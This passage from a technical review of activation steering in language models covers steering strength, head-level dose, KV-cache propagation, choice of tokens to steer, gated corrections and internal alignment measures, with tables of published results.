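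The table applies published settings to two hypothetical cases and shows how many gaps a typical example without the trait would move. The class averages are one $\sigma$ apart in the overlapping case and $9s$ apart in the separated case. Both cases assume equal classes with the decision boundary halfway between them.

| Published setting | Unit of α | Overlapping | Separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI on heads, α = 15 | Standard deviations, all examples | 15 | 7.7 |
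| Difference of means on heads, α = 6 | Gaps | 6 | 6 |
| Fixed shift on a whole layer, α = 4 | Gaps | 4 | 4 |
| Target projection on a whole layer, α = 36 | Standard deviations, examples with the trait | 32 | 5 |
| Mirror projection on a whole layer, α = 4 | Twice the distance to the boundary | 4 | 4 |
| Projective steering on heads, α = 2.75 | The head's own deviation | −1.4 | −1.4 |

Target projection's 36 standard deviations are close to a fixed shift of 4 or 5 gaps when the classes are well separated, as they were in the layers tested. The standard deviation is also small because the paper measured it on averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens. In a head with overlapping classes, the same 36 would be a far larger shift relative to the gap. Projective steering's entry is negative because it moves this example further from the trait.

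None of these conversions can be done with $\alpha$ alone. For others to reuse its setting, a paper has to publish $\sigma$ or $g$ for every steered head.

### The total dose

Shifting two heads by the same number of standard deviations can have very different effects on the residual stream. For example, at $\alpha = 15$, a head with $\sigma = 0.2$ adds a vector of length 1.5 if its slice of the output projection halves the length of vectors along the target direction. A head with $\sigma = 1$ adds a vector of length 30 if its slice doubles the length.

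The contributions of several heads then combine. For heads in one layer, the squared length of the total is

$$\lVert b \rVert^2 = \alpha^2 \sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} \sigma_i \sigma_j\, (W_i u_i)\cdot(W_j u_j)$$

If the $K$ contributions have equal length and point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows with $\alpha\sqrt{K}$. If they all point the same way, it grows with $\alpha K$. With 48 heads at $\alpha = 15$ and contributions of length 1 per unit of $\alpha$, the sum has length 104 in the first case and 720 in the second. Contributions that oppose each other partly cancel. Across layers the sum is only a rough guide, because what earlier layers add changes the output of later ones.

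Li and colleagues found that the best strength was 20 when steering 48 selected heads and 5 when steering all 1,024. Multiplying strength by the square root of the number of heads gives similar doses for the two settings, 139 and 160, while multiplying by the number of heads itself gives 960 and 5,120. This is only suggestive evidence for the square-root rule, because the heads differ in $\sigma$ and $W_i$, and steering the selected heads disturbed ordinary text more than steering all of them.

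The pattern still shows why $K$ and $\alpha$ need to be swept together. If Li and colleagues had kept $\alpha$ at 20 both for selected heads and for all heads, they would have steered all heads at four times the best strength for that setting and overstated the value of selecting heads. A test that removes heads one by one, like the one in *COMPASS*, has the opposite problem, because the total steering strength falls with the number of heads unless the experimenter raises $\alpha$ to compensate.

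When Eshraghi and colleagues steered a whole layer toward fear, the best $\alpha$ rose as they steered a smaller fraction of tokens. A strength tuned while steering every token is therefore likely to be too weak when only some tokens are steered.

### Success across 16,200 settings

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ran the largest sweep of strength and head count for attention-head steering. They steered 12 shares of the heads (1% to 10% in one-point steps, 50% and 100%), each at strengths from 1 to 10. They repeated these 120 combinations for three models, three tasks, three steering rules and five ways of ranking heads, which gave 16,200 settings. They ran each setting on 50 prompts, for a total of 810,000 responses.

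Success rose with both $\alpha$ and the share of heads, levelled off at a point that depended on the task, and then fell. The table shows the best setting for the difference of means, along with the average over all 120 combinations for the same ranking of heads.

| Model and task | Share of heads | α | Best success | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 9% | 7 | 0.94 | 0.41 |
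| Qwen, less sycophancy | 2% | 6 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, verse | 9% | 9 | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| OLMo, refusal | 9% | 10 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| OLMo, less sycophancy | 6% | 8 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| OLMo, verse | 9% | 10 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| SOLAR, refusal | 8% | 10 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| SOLAR, less sycophancy | 1% | 9 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| SOLAR, verse | 8% | 6 | 0.96 | 0.46 |

Qwen wrote acceptable verse 96% of the time at its best setting but only 36% of the time on average across settings, so a moderate error in $\alpha$ or $K$ could ruin the result. On the haiku task, steering still worked with much larger errors.

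Five of the nine best settings also lie at an upper limit of the search. The selection rule allowed only shares of heads below 10%, so 9% was the highest possible, and no strength went above 10. For refusal and verse in OLMo, both values are at their limits, and a better setting may lie outside the grid. The lowest strength in the grid, one full gap ($\alpha = 1$), may be too high for steering every head, since steering all heads at that strength already matched steering a few heads at higher strengths on some tasks.

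### Why more strength stops helping

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) gives a theoretical account of such curves for whole-layer steering with the difference of means. It simplifies language heavily by assuming that each concept is a separate set of tokens, that a context contains tokens from only one concept, and that a token is more likely after a context of its own concept than after a context of any other. The model it analyzes stores a vector for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get the vocabulary scores, with no attention or layers. This model reproduces the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

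For a token $z$, let $M(z)$ be its average log-probability after contexts with the concept minus its average after contexts without it. Under these assumptions, steering with strength $\alpha$ changes the token's probability from $p_0(z)$ to

$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p_0(z')\, e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token becomes more likely as long as its $M$ is above the current probability-weighted average of $M$. Steering keeps raising that average, so most tokens become more likely at first and less likely later. Only the tokens with the highest $M$ keep becoming more likely. In the following made-up example, tokens A and B belong to the target concept, with $M = 2$ and $M = 1$, and C stands for everything else, with $M = -1$.

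| α | A | B | C | Target concept (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove for their model. By $\alpha = 2$ the concept is nearly certain, so further steering mostly replaces B with A, which barely strengthens the trait and makes the wording less varied.

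They also derive the cost on ordinary text. Cross-entropy measures how poorly the model predicts the actual next token, and for small $\alpha$ it rises by

$$\Delta \mathrm{CE} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2} \sum_j \pi_j\, \mathrm{Var}_j(M)$$

where $\pi_j$ is the frequency of context $j$ and $\mathrm{Var}_j(M)$ is the variance of $M$ over the tokens that may follow it. Doubling a small $\alpha$ therefore quadruples the damage. The square law breaks down at high strength. In a real transformer, normalisation limits the length of the final vector, so as $\alpha$ grows the steering vector drowns out the prompt. The output then no longer depends on the question, and cross-entropy levels off. The same limit should apply to fixed shifts on heads, which also add a constant vector to the residual stream, provided that their contributions don't cancel.

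Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven language models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and sycophancy. At every strength, they had a judge model check 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and they measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. In every model, cross-entropy rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction, then levelled off. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped, but in some cases punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated before the concept became dominant. The predictions were less accurate about which tokens would become most likely, since these were generally the tokens with the most extreme $M$ only when the researchers steered the final layer.

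In the theory, the concept never weakens as steering strength increases, but in the head experiments the success rate eventually fell. These results are consistent if the fall came from declining quality, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it was also fluent and relevant. Multiplying a rising S-curve for the concept by a falling curve for quality gives a curve that rises and then falls. ITI's combined score for truth and informativeness also rises and then falls, for a similar reason.

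### Limiting overshoot

One safeguard restores the activation's original length after the shift:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\, \frac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert}$$

Rescaling the shifted activation to its original length limits the total change to twice that length, however large $\alpha$ is. But it also shrinks everything in the activation outside the steering direction. If a head's output is $(1, 1)$ and the shift adds 10 to the first number, rescaling turns $(11, 1)$ into about $(1.41, 0.13)$, which reduces the second number by 87%.

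There is little evidence that restoring length helps. Eshraghi and colleagues applied it to all their steering methods together with a limit on the activations and a penalty on repeated words, so their results don't isolate the effect of any of the three. The penalty also hides repetition, a symptom of overshoot, without reducing the shift.

Clamping limits the projection instead of the length. A simple version applies the shift but stops at a chosen value $c$, and does not change activations already beyond $c$. Target projection is similar, since it moves activations to a set value and no further, and it has been better studied. In the compassion experiments on Llama-3.3-70B, a fixed shift lengthened responses from about 360 to about 1,000 tokens at $\alpha \ge 4$. With target and mirror projection, responses were no longer than the well-behaved model's at any strength tried. Those two rules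 also moved activations about a third as far along the direction as the fixed shift did for honesty, and orders of magnitude less for compassion.

That is good evidence for input-dependent limits in whole layers, though the limit and the decision to skip well-behaved tokens changed together. Strictly clamping heads to their normal range could make steering less effective, since ITI worked best in LLaMA-7B at a strength that pushed each head far outside that range. A single head supplies only a small part of the residual stream, so limiting the length of the combined vector $b$ relative to the stream seems more sensible than limiting each head separately.

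### Recognising too little and too much

Steering that is too weak hardly changes the text, but it may still shift the probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that a concept's tokens can become much more likely yet remain too rare to appear in sampled responses. Comparing the log-probabilities of fixed responses with and without the trait reveals this shift and distinguishes weak steering from a direction that has no effect. If the log-probabilities move the wrong way, the steering direction has the wrong sign, and increasing the strength will make the problem worse.

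Excessive steering has more varied symptoms. Responses may become repetitive, much longer or full of punctuation. A model steered for truthfulness may answer questions with "I have no comment". At very high strength, the most likely tokens are just words for the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "brilliant" and "superior" for sycophancy. A judge that checks only for the concept could still rate such text highly. Comparing the next-token probabilities after two unrelated prompts is a more direct test, because they become nearly identical when the steering vector outweighs the prompt's influence.

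On tasks with right answers, lower accuracy may be the only sign of steering too strongly. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, accuracy gains on the image questions shrank from $\alpha = 3$ upward in two of the three models. The third, Gemma, which started with the lowest accuracy, tolerated stronger steering.

### A tuning procedure

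After setting aside data for tuning and for the final test, the experimenter should fix a quality floor before looking at any results. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* accepts only settings that keep at least 90% of the well-behaved model's coherence score. For honesty in Llama, that score was 95, so the floor was 85.5, and the best setting for target projection passed with 87. A floor of 93% would have excluded that setting but still admitted the chosen fixed shift, which scored 89, so an experimenter who set the floor after seeing the scores could determine which method won.

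To choose the range of strengths, Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then searching only below it for the strongest trait that stays within the quality budget. For heads, that upper limit has to be found separately for each $K$. Starting $\alpha$ at a quarter of a gap and doubling it covers the range in a few steps, and a finer grid can then search around the best region. If the best point lies at an edge of the grid, the grid needs extending.

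Trait and quality scores are worth publishing for every tested combination of $\alpha$ and $K$, since the best combination alone doesn't show how narrow the peak is. Small samples also make the peak's location unreliable. With 50 prompts, a success rate of 0.94 has a standard error of about 0.03, so settings that differ by one or two successful prompts are practically tied. Among tied settings, the one with the smallest dose is the safest choice.

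Random directions also need to be tested across a range of strengths, with the combined vector matched in length to that of the chosen directions. Li and colleagues shifted each head by the same number of standard deviations along random directions as along difference-of-means directions. But directions chosen for one trait may reinforce each other in the residual stream, while random ones mostly don't, so the combined vector may have been much shorter in the random control. Matching its length, $\lVert b \rVert$, in each layer would remove this difference.

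The projective steering experiments come closest to this procedure. The researchers fixed the heads first, tried 33 strengths on the tuning half of the image pairs, and chose the one with the highest average gain among those at which no model lost more than two points. Fixing the heads first saves computation, but the resulting strength holds only for those heads. On the tuning half, average accuracy rose by 7.7 points in Gemma, 1.3 in InternVL and 6.6 in Ministral. On the test half, it rose by 7.9, 1.4 and 6.5 points, so choosing the strength on the tuning half caused little overfitting.

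By contrast, the 90% coherence study reports scores from the same sweep used to choose its layers and strengths. With 80 layers and several strengths to choose from, and an uncertainty of about three points on each honesty score, luck probably inflated the best score somewhat. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used the same 50 prompt pairs to rank heads, compute vectors and tune both settings. On other datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. Those datasets also contained different kinds of request, such as opinions from experts instead of haiku, so the drop reflects both overfitting and a harder test. Separating the two effects would require one test set of fresh prompts of the original kind and another from a new source.

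## Choosing the tokens and turns to steer

After choosing the heads, rule and strength, the experimenter has to choose which tokens to steer. ITI steers every token of the answer as the model writes it, and the version stored as a bias also steers the tokens of the question. Other methods steer a single token, or only the tokens that meet some condition.

Steering a token affects only that token and later ones, because each token attends only to itself and earlier ones. The model predicts each new token from the activations at the previous one, so it predicts the first token of a reply from the activations at the last token of the prompt. Code that steers only generated tokens therefore can't change the first token of the reply. This can matter for refusals, where the first token may determine how the reply continues.

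| Tokens steered | What steering can change | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The first word directly, later words indirectly | Change how the model processes the earlier prompt |
| Whole prompt | The processing of the question and everything after it | React to what the model writes |
| Every generated token | Every word after the first | Change the first word or the processing of the question |
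| Tokens that meet a condition | Words that follow a detected problem | Correct problems that the test misses |
| A random subset | The same words as steering every token, with less steering in total | Concentrate on the tokens that need it |

### How the KV cache carries steering forward

While a model generates text, the software stores the keys and values of every earlier token at every layer in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them at each step. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues, 2025) describes how a steered activation spreads to later layers and later tokens, where repeated additions can build up into oversteering.

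Suppose the code adds a vector $\delta$ to the residual stream after layer $\ell$ at token $s$. Ignoring normalisation, the following happens:

1. Layer $\ell+1$ computes its keys and values at $s$ from the altered stream. Each head stores $k + W_K\delta$ and $v + W_V\delta$ instead of $k$ and $v$, where $W_K$ and $W_V$ are its key and value matrices.
2. The altered stream continues upward, so all later layers also store altered keys and values at $s$.
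3. At a later token $t$, steered or not, each head in layer $\ell+1$ compares its query $q$ with the altered key. The score for $s$ changes by $q \cdot W_K\delta/\sqrt{d}$, so the head may give $s$ more or less weight.
4. The head then averages the altered values. If the attention weights stay the same, its output changes by $A\,W_V\delta$, where $A$ is the total weight that $t$ gives to steered tokens.
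5. This alters the stream at $t$, and with it the keys and values that higher layers store there for later tokens to use.

The fourth step explains how the effect can grow during a conversation while $\alpha$ stays the same. If the code steers only the model's replies, $A$ is close to zero at the start of the first reply. Some turns later, steered text may receive 60% of the attention, and the cached values then change the head's output by $0.6\,W_V\delta$.

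But the cache can carry this change through only a limited number of moves between tokens, because each move also goes up at least one layer. For a given text, the keys and values in layer $\ell$ and below are therefore exactly what they would be without steering. If steering makes the model write something repetitive, though, every layer processes those words on all later turns, so the text can carry the effect without this limit.

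### What remains when only heads are steered

Steering heads reduces the problem but does not remove it. Layer $\ell$ computes its keys and values for a token before the code changes a head's output in that layer, so they stay the same. The next layer receives $W_i\delta_i$ from the steered head, and the five steps then apply with this vector in place of $\delta$. ITI steers 48 heads across many layers, so it alters the cache in every layer above the lowest steered head.

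Steering heads in the last layer doesn't alter the cache, since no later layer computes keys or values from the result. *COMPASS* steered last-layer heads in Llama-3.1-8B, so any lasting effect there must come from the words the model generated.

In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) observed the cache effect directly in a method that corrects a few heads. They ran steered and unsteered copies of Gemma on the same text, so only the corrections could make the two caches differ. In a layer above the corrected heads, certain tokens received more attention at every later step. They show this for two mathematics problems and suggest that the model can retrieve corrected steps more easily, although more attention to a token doesn't by itself improve the solution.

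### Steering over twenty turns

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) steered one whole layer of Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations on five concepts, keeping the cache from turn to turn. A judge model rated whether each reply expressed the concept and whether it was fluent. The table shows the percentage of replies that met both criteria.

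| Method | First turn | Twentieth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 93 | 80 |
| System prompt | 91 | 71 |
| Linear-AcT | 52 | 37 |
| Difference of means | 36 | 10 |

Contrastive covariance steering takes the difference between the target concept's average activation and the average over all concepts. It then keeps only the part of that difference along directions in which the target varies more than the other concepts do, which removes incidental features such as topic or style. Linear-AcT rescales and shifts each number in the activation separately.

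Steering with the difference of means worked less well in later turns because the model fell into repetition loops. Steering with the cleaner direction declined much less under the same caching, so keeping a steered cache doesn't necessarily ruin a long conversation. But the difference of means already did badly on the first turn, where the researchers had tuned every method, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a strong version of it would perform in later turns.

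The experiment also can't separate the effect of the altered keys and values from the effect of the model's earlier words. Recomputing the cache from the text without steering before each turn would remove the stored changes but keep the words. This would require one extra pass over the conversation per turn.

Skipping tokens that don't need steering may also help keep replies coherent. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, a fixed shift toward compassion made replies less coherent over ten turns, while target and mirror projection, which skip such tokens, kept them coherent. These methods also steered whole layers rather than individual heads.

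### Steering only the beginning

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, trained vectors for one whole layer and compared different sets of tokens. The table shows an overall score from 0 to 2 that combines concept expression, relevance and fluency, with the concept score alone in brackets. The researchers picked the best setting for each score separately.

| Tokens steered | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-32B |
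|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and reply | 0.65 (0.97) | 0.86 (1.17) | 0.93 (1.27) |
| Whole prompt | 0.54 (1.12) | 0.71 (1.41) | 0.88 (1.58) |
| First four of the prompt | 0.59 (0.63) | 0.73 (0.85) | 0.94 (0.97) |
| Last four of the prompt | 0.69 (0.83) | 0.77 (1.03) | 1.08 (1.24) |
| First two and last two | 0.70 (0.82) | 0.92 (1.14) | 1.16 (1.33) |

Steering the whole prompt made the outputs express the concept most strongly but gave the lowest overall scores. Steering four prompt tokens was enough to get the best overall score in all three models. But the prompts averaged only 13 to 21 tokens, so four tokens were about a fifth to a third of the average prompt.

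Steering four prompt tokens had a larger advantage over steering every token when the model also had to solve grade-school math problems. Qwen got 97% right without steering, 78.2% with four prompt tokens steered and 6.6% with every token steered. With prompts of about 1,000 tokens, though, the two Gemma models expressed concepts less successfully when four tokens were steered, with overall scores of 0.36 and 0.49, than when every token was steered, with scores of 0.66 and 0.64. Qwen still scored higher with four tokens steered, at 1.04 compared with 0.75.

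Bao and colleagues argue that vectors made for steering every token can't simply be reused on a few prompt tokens, because the best directions differ and the strength needs retuning. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, still got good results with ordinary difference-of-means directions by retuning the strength for each number of tokens. They steered a whole layer at either the last prompt token alone or that token and the next four, in four models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. On safety, sentiment, politeness and two formatting tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering every token and lowered general accuracy less.

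In the formatting tasks, steering at the start influenced how the model wrote its final answer, even though it had to reason through a mathematics problem first. Zhu and Zhu do not establish whether the effect reached the answer through the altered activations or the generated words. Steering attention heads can also affect later tokens through either route, except in the last layer, where it can do so only through the generated words.

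Steering fewer tokens usually requires more strength at each one, as Eshraghi and colleagues also found. Zhu and Zhu derive an exchange rate for a single attention head. Steering a set of tokens $S$ at strength $\lambda$ has roughly the same effect on the head's output as steering only token $j$ at

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention given to token $i$ before steering. For example, if ten tokens each receive 2% of the attention and the last prompt token is one of them, steering it alone requires ten times the strength. If it receives 10% and the other nine receive 2% each, 2.8 times is enough. The match is exact only if steering leaves the attention weights unchanged. It also doesn't give the best strength for behaviour, since a perfect match would reproduce the side effects of steering every token as well.

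Belitsky and colleagues edit the key-value cache once, after the model has processed the prompt. They shift the keys and values of the prompt's last token in every layer, then let the model write without further changes. To encourage step-by-step reasoning, they computed the shifts from examples with and without written reasoning. Accuracy rose in 20 of 24 combinations of model and test, and was higher than with conventional activation steering in 19. On GSM8K, the mathematics test, accuracy changed by only −1.4 to +0.8 points. The method isn't head-output steering, because it changes the keys and values of all heads, but it avoids repeated additions during generation.

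### Steering tokens at random

Eshraghi and colleagues used a weighted coin flip at each token to decide whether to steer it. The table gives their whole-layer results for Gemma-2-2B as changes in the probability that a classifier assigned to toxicity or fear.

| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Increase in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
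| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering about a tenth of the tokens reduced toxicity nearly half as much as steering 87% of them, but increased fear only a twentieth as much. This may be because changing a single word can divert a toxic continuation, while an emotional tone has to build up over many words. Every row used the same steering strength, which puts the runs that steered fewer tokens at a disadvantage.

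Random steering is mainly useful as a control. If a gate (a test that decides when to steer) selects 30% of tokens, steering those tokens should work better than steering a random 30%. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a similar design for whole layers, varying which tokens are steered while keeping the direction, layer, strength and number of steered tokens fixed.

### Adjusting the strength at each token

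A gate can also set the strength instead of switching steering on and off. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, combine any steering rule $T$ with a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

$$h' = (1 - g(h))\,h + g(h)\,T(h)$$

For a fixed shift, the gate multiplies the added vector by $g(h)$. The gate is a linear classifier that estimates how likely an activation is to come from undesired text. In the toxicity experiments, the researchers trained one classifier per layer on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They used each sentence's average activation because they had no labels for single tokens.

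They steered the attention output after the output projection had summed the contributions of all heads. Their results therefore concern whole attention layers, even for the version based on ITI. The table shows the percentage of toxic output at the best strength that kept perplexity from rising more than 5% and MMLU accuracy from falling more than 3%.

| Model | No steering | ITI-style shift | With gate | Difference of means | With gate |
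|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5 | 16.5 | 11.8 | 13.7 | 8.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5 | 7.0 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 18.8 | 13.8 | 14.2 | 9.8 |

The gate reduced toxicity in all six comparisons, probably because leaving neutral text alone allowed stronger steering elsewhere within the same limits.

A classifier that has learned nothing outputs values around 0.5, so it steers every token at about half strength. A confidently wrong classifier does more harm. *GAPS* (2026) compared two gates while removing concepts from small models. One of them, CAST, steers when an activation is similar enough to a reference direction. Both gates kept MMLU performance close to normal in Gemma-3-4B, but in Qwen-3-1.7B at high strength, performance fell further with CAST than with no gate.

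A gate may also react too late, after the model has written something wrong. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) addresses this with backtracking. A classifier checks each new token, and if the probability of undesired behaviour exceeds a threshold, the software goes back several tokens and regenerates them with steering. Raising the threshold reduces unnecessary steering but lets more undesired behaviour through.

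### Correcting heads when they drift

Manifold-guided attention steering (MAGS) applies a gate to individual heads and is meant to catch mistakes in the middle of a solution. A constant shift might prevent these mistakes only by disturbing correct steps too.

Li, Guruprasad and colleagues sampled up to eight solutions per problem and kept the problems with both right and wrong ones. For each head and problem, they subtracted the average output over the right solutions from the average over the wrong ones. Taking the difference within a problem removes most of what depends on its topic. They then found the few directions that account for most of these differences and stored them as the rows of a matrix $B$. With $\mu_c$ for the head's average output over all right solutions, the gate computes

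$$d(t) = \lVert B\,(o(t) - \mu_c) \rVert^2$$

When $d(t)$ exceeds the head's threshold, the code corrects the output:

$$o'(t) = o(t) - \alpha\,B^\top B\,(o(t) - \mu_c)$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this removes the entire deviation along the error directions and leaves the orthogonal components unchanged. With one error direction, it is projective steering at strength −1, with a threshold and an average taken only from correct solutions.

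The gate makes two kinds of unnecessary correction. It corrects some tokens in solutions that are already right, because each threshold is a percentile of the scores in such solutions. At the 95th percentile, it would fire about 25 times per head in a typical 500-token correct solution. The gate also corrects outputs that deviate strongly from $\mu_c$ in the direction opposite to the errors, because the score is a squared length and doesn't depend on the sign of the deviation.

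The method steers the one or three heads whose scores best separate wrong solutions from right ones. The paper highlights heads that rank a random wrong solution above a random right one more than 65% of the time, which is a low threshold. This test also compares whole solutions, so it doesn't show that the gate fires at the step where the mistake occurs.

The table shows accuracy in percent. HumanEval and MBPP test programming.

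| Model | Test | No steering | ITI | MAGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 47.8 | 49.8 | 53.0 |
| | GSM8K | 86.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 |
| | HumanEval | 56.1 | 57.3 | 60.4 |
| | MBPP | 56.2 | 54.8 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | MATH-500 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
| | GSM8K | 89.9 | 91.3 | 91.3 |
| | HumanEval | 56.0 | 46.3 | 60.4 |
| | MBPP | 58.7 | 55.7 | 60.4 |

MAGS improved on the unsteered model every time, but the gains were small. All of its 95% confidence intervals overlap those of the unsteered model, and the gain on HumanEval was about seven of 164 problems. Since both versions answered the same questions, a paired comparison would be more sensitive than comparing intervals.

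The largest gain, 5.2 points for Llama on MATH-500, comes from the best of six MAGS settings tried on that test. Two settings scored 53.0%, and the other four scored between 49.2% and 50.2%. ITI's 49.8% is also the best of nine settings, but its worst setting scored 21.4%, so MAGS was at least much less sensitive to its settings than ITI.

The comparison with ITI doesn't isolate the gate's effect, because MAGS also uses fewer heads, different directions and a different rule. Applying the same correction at every token would show how much the gate contributes. MAGS also didn't always beat ITI. When GPT-OSS-20B generated descriptions of molecules, ITI raised the share of valid ones from 50.4% to 57.8%, while MAGS raised it to 54.8%. MAGS did better on how strongly the molecules were predicted to bind to a target protein.

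### When a gate is worth the trouble

| Method | Where it acts | What sets the steering | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGS | One or three heads | Deviation along error directions | Right and wrong solutions to the same problems |
| Dynamically scaled steering | Whole attention output | A classifier's probability | Neutral examples |
| Random subset | Whole layer | A coin flip | None |
| Short prefix | Whole layer | Position | None |

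If the trait should be present in every reply, such as a polite tone, a gate that decides when to steer is of little use. It is sensible to start by steering only the last prompt token, then add the first few generated tokens if the effect is too weak or fades. The evidence for this comes from steering whole layers, so anyone steering heads should also test steering every token. A shift stored in the weights applies to every token, so it can't be gated or limited to the first few.

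A gate is more useful when only some inputs need steering and steering the others at the same strength would damage their outputs. Toxicity reduction is one such case, and it has the strongest evidence for gating. A gate can also, in principle, trigger steering at the right moment when a model makes a reasoning mistake, but the results for attention heads have so far been modest.

False alarms matter more when fewer tokens need correction. Suppose 2% of tokens need it, and a gate fires on 80% of those and 5% of the others. In 1,000 tokens, it makes 16 useful corrections and 49 unnecessary ones. That may still be better than steering all 1,000, if an unnecessary correction does little harm.

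Before adopting a gate, an experimenter should compare it with two alternatives, which are applying the same intervention to every token at a retuned strength and using a random gate that steers the same share of tokens. The experimenter should also measure misses and false alarms on both ordinary text and text the steered model has written, because steering changes the activations the gate depends on. If the gate doesn't clearly beat both alternatives, the simpler method is preferable.

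## How steering changes measures inside the model

Experimenters can check whether steering has worked using numbers computed from activations, similar to those a gate uses. These internal alignment measures are quick to compute because they need no generated text or judge. But steering changes some of them by an amount that follows from arithmetic alone, regardless of what the model then writes.

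### The measures

Let $h$ be an activation before steering, $h'$ the same activation afterwards, and $u$ the target direction.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | $u \cdot h'$ | How far the activation lies along the target direction |
| Cosine similarity | $u \cdot h' / \lVert h' \rVert$ | How closely the two directions match, from −1 to 1 |
| Change in length | $\lVert h' \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$ | How much longer or shorter the activation has become |
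| Distance to a reference run | $\lVert h' - h_{\text{ref}} \rVert$ | How far the activation is from that of a well-behaved run |
| Probe score | $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot h' + b)$ | The probability of the trait, according to a classifier |
| KL divergence | $\sum_z p(z)\log\frac{p(z)}{p'(z)}$ | How far the next-token probabilities moved from $p$ to $p'$ |

The reference run might use the same model with an instruction to be honest in the system prompt. Both runs should process the same text, because different words would also affect the distance.

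KL divergence measures how much steering changes the model's output distribution, not its activations. It doesn't show whether the change is an improvement, so a model that becomes more truthful and one that becomes incoherent can have the same value. Li and colleagues measured it on text unrelated to the steering target, where any change is a side effect.

### What follows from arithmetic

Suppose an activation has length 10 and projection 1 on $u$, and a fixed shift adds $5u$. The shift raises the projection to 6 but doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to $u$, which has length $\sqrt{99}$. The activation's length becomes $\sqrt{36 + 99} \approx 11.6$, and its cosine with $u$ rises from 0.10 to $6/11.6 \approx 0.52$. Shifting along a random direction would give the same figures if the initial projection were also 1, so the rise doesn't show that the model has responded.

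Cosine also becomes less informative as the strength grows. Adding $20u$ to the same activation gives a cosine of 0.90, and adding $40u$ gives 0.97, so a cosine close to 1 may not reveal that the steering is far too strong. A given strength also raises the cosine less when the activation is longer to begin with. An activation of length 40 and projection 4 starts with the same cosine of 0.10, but adding $5u$ raises it only to 0.22.

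Matching an activation's projection onto $u$ to that of a reference run may bring the two activations only slightly closer. Suppose both have length 10, the steered activation has projection 1 and the reference has projection 6, and their components perpendicular to $u$ are also perpendicular to each other. Adding $5u$ to the steered activation matches the projections but reduces the distance between the activations only from 13.7 to 12.8.

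A probe at the steered site gives no independent evidence. Steering adds $5\,\theta \cdot u$ to the probe's logit, so the score rises for any probe whose weights $\theta$ have a positive dot product with $u$, even one trained on different examples.

A measurement in a later layer also includes the added vector, because the residual stream carries it forward. If an experimenter adds $5u$ at layer 10 and the projection at layer 20 rises by 5, the layers in between have contributed nothing along $u$. A rise of 8 means they reinforced the shift, and a rise of 2 means they partly cancelled it. To isolate their contribution, the experimenter subtracts the added vector, which for a steered head is $W_i\delta_i$. Evidence that the model has responded must come from what later layers add or remove, from independent probes on those changes, or from behaviour.

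### Direction and length

Aparin and Gaintseva found that probes can detect a concept from the direction of a residual-stream activation but hardly at all from its length. This held across seven models and four datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Scaling every activation to length one changed probe accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in any of the 28 model-dataset combinations, and probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%.

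In Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation of activation lengths at the last prompt token was about 53% of the average, compared with 6% to 9% in the Llama and Qwen models. Length still contained almost no information about the concept, so large variation in length doesn't mean that a model uses length to represent a trait.

These results suggest that cosine is better than projection for comparing how strongly activations of different lengths express a concept. But averaging cosine over a whole prompt can mislead, because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an unusually long activation, so a fixed shift barely changes its direction. Activation lengths vary much less among the tokens that instruction-tuned models generate.

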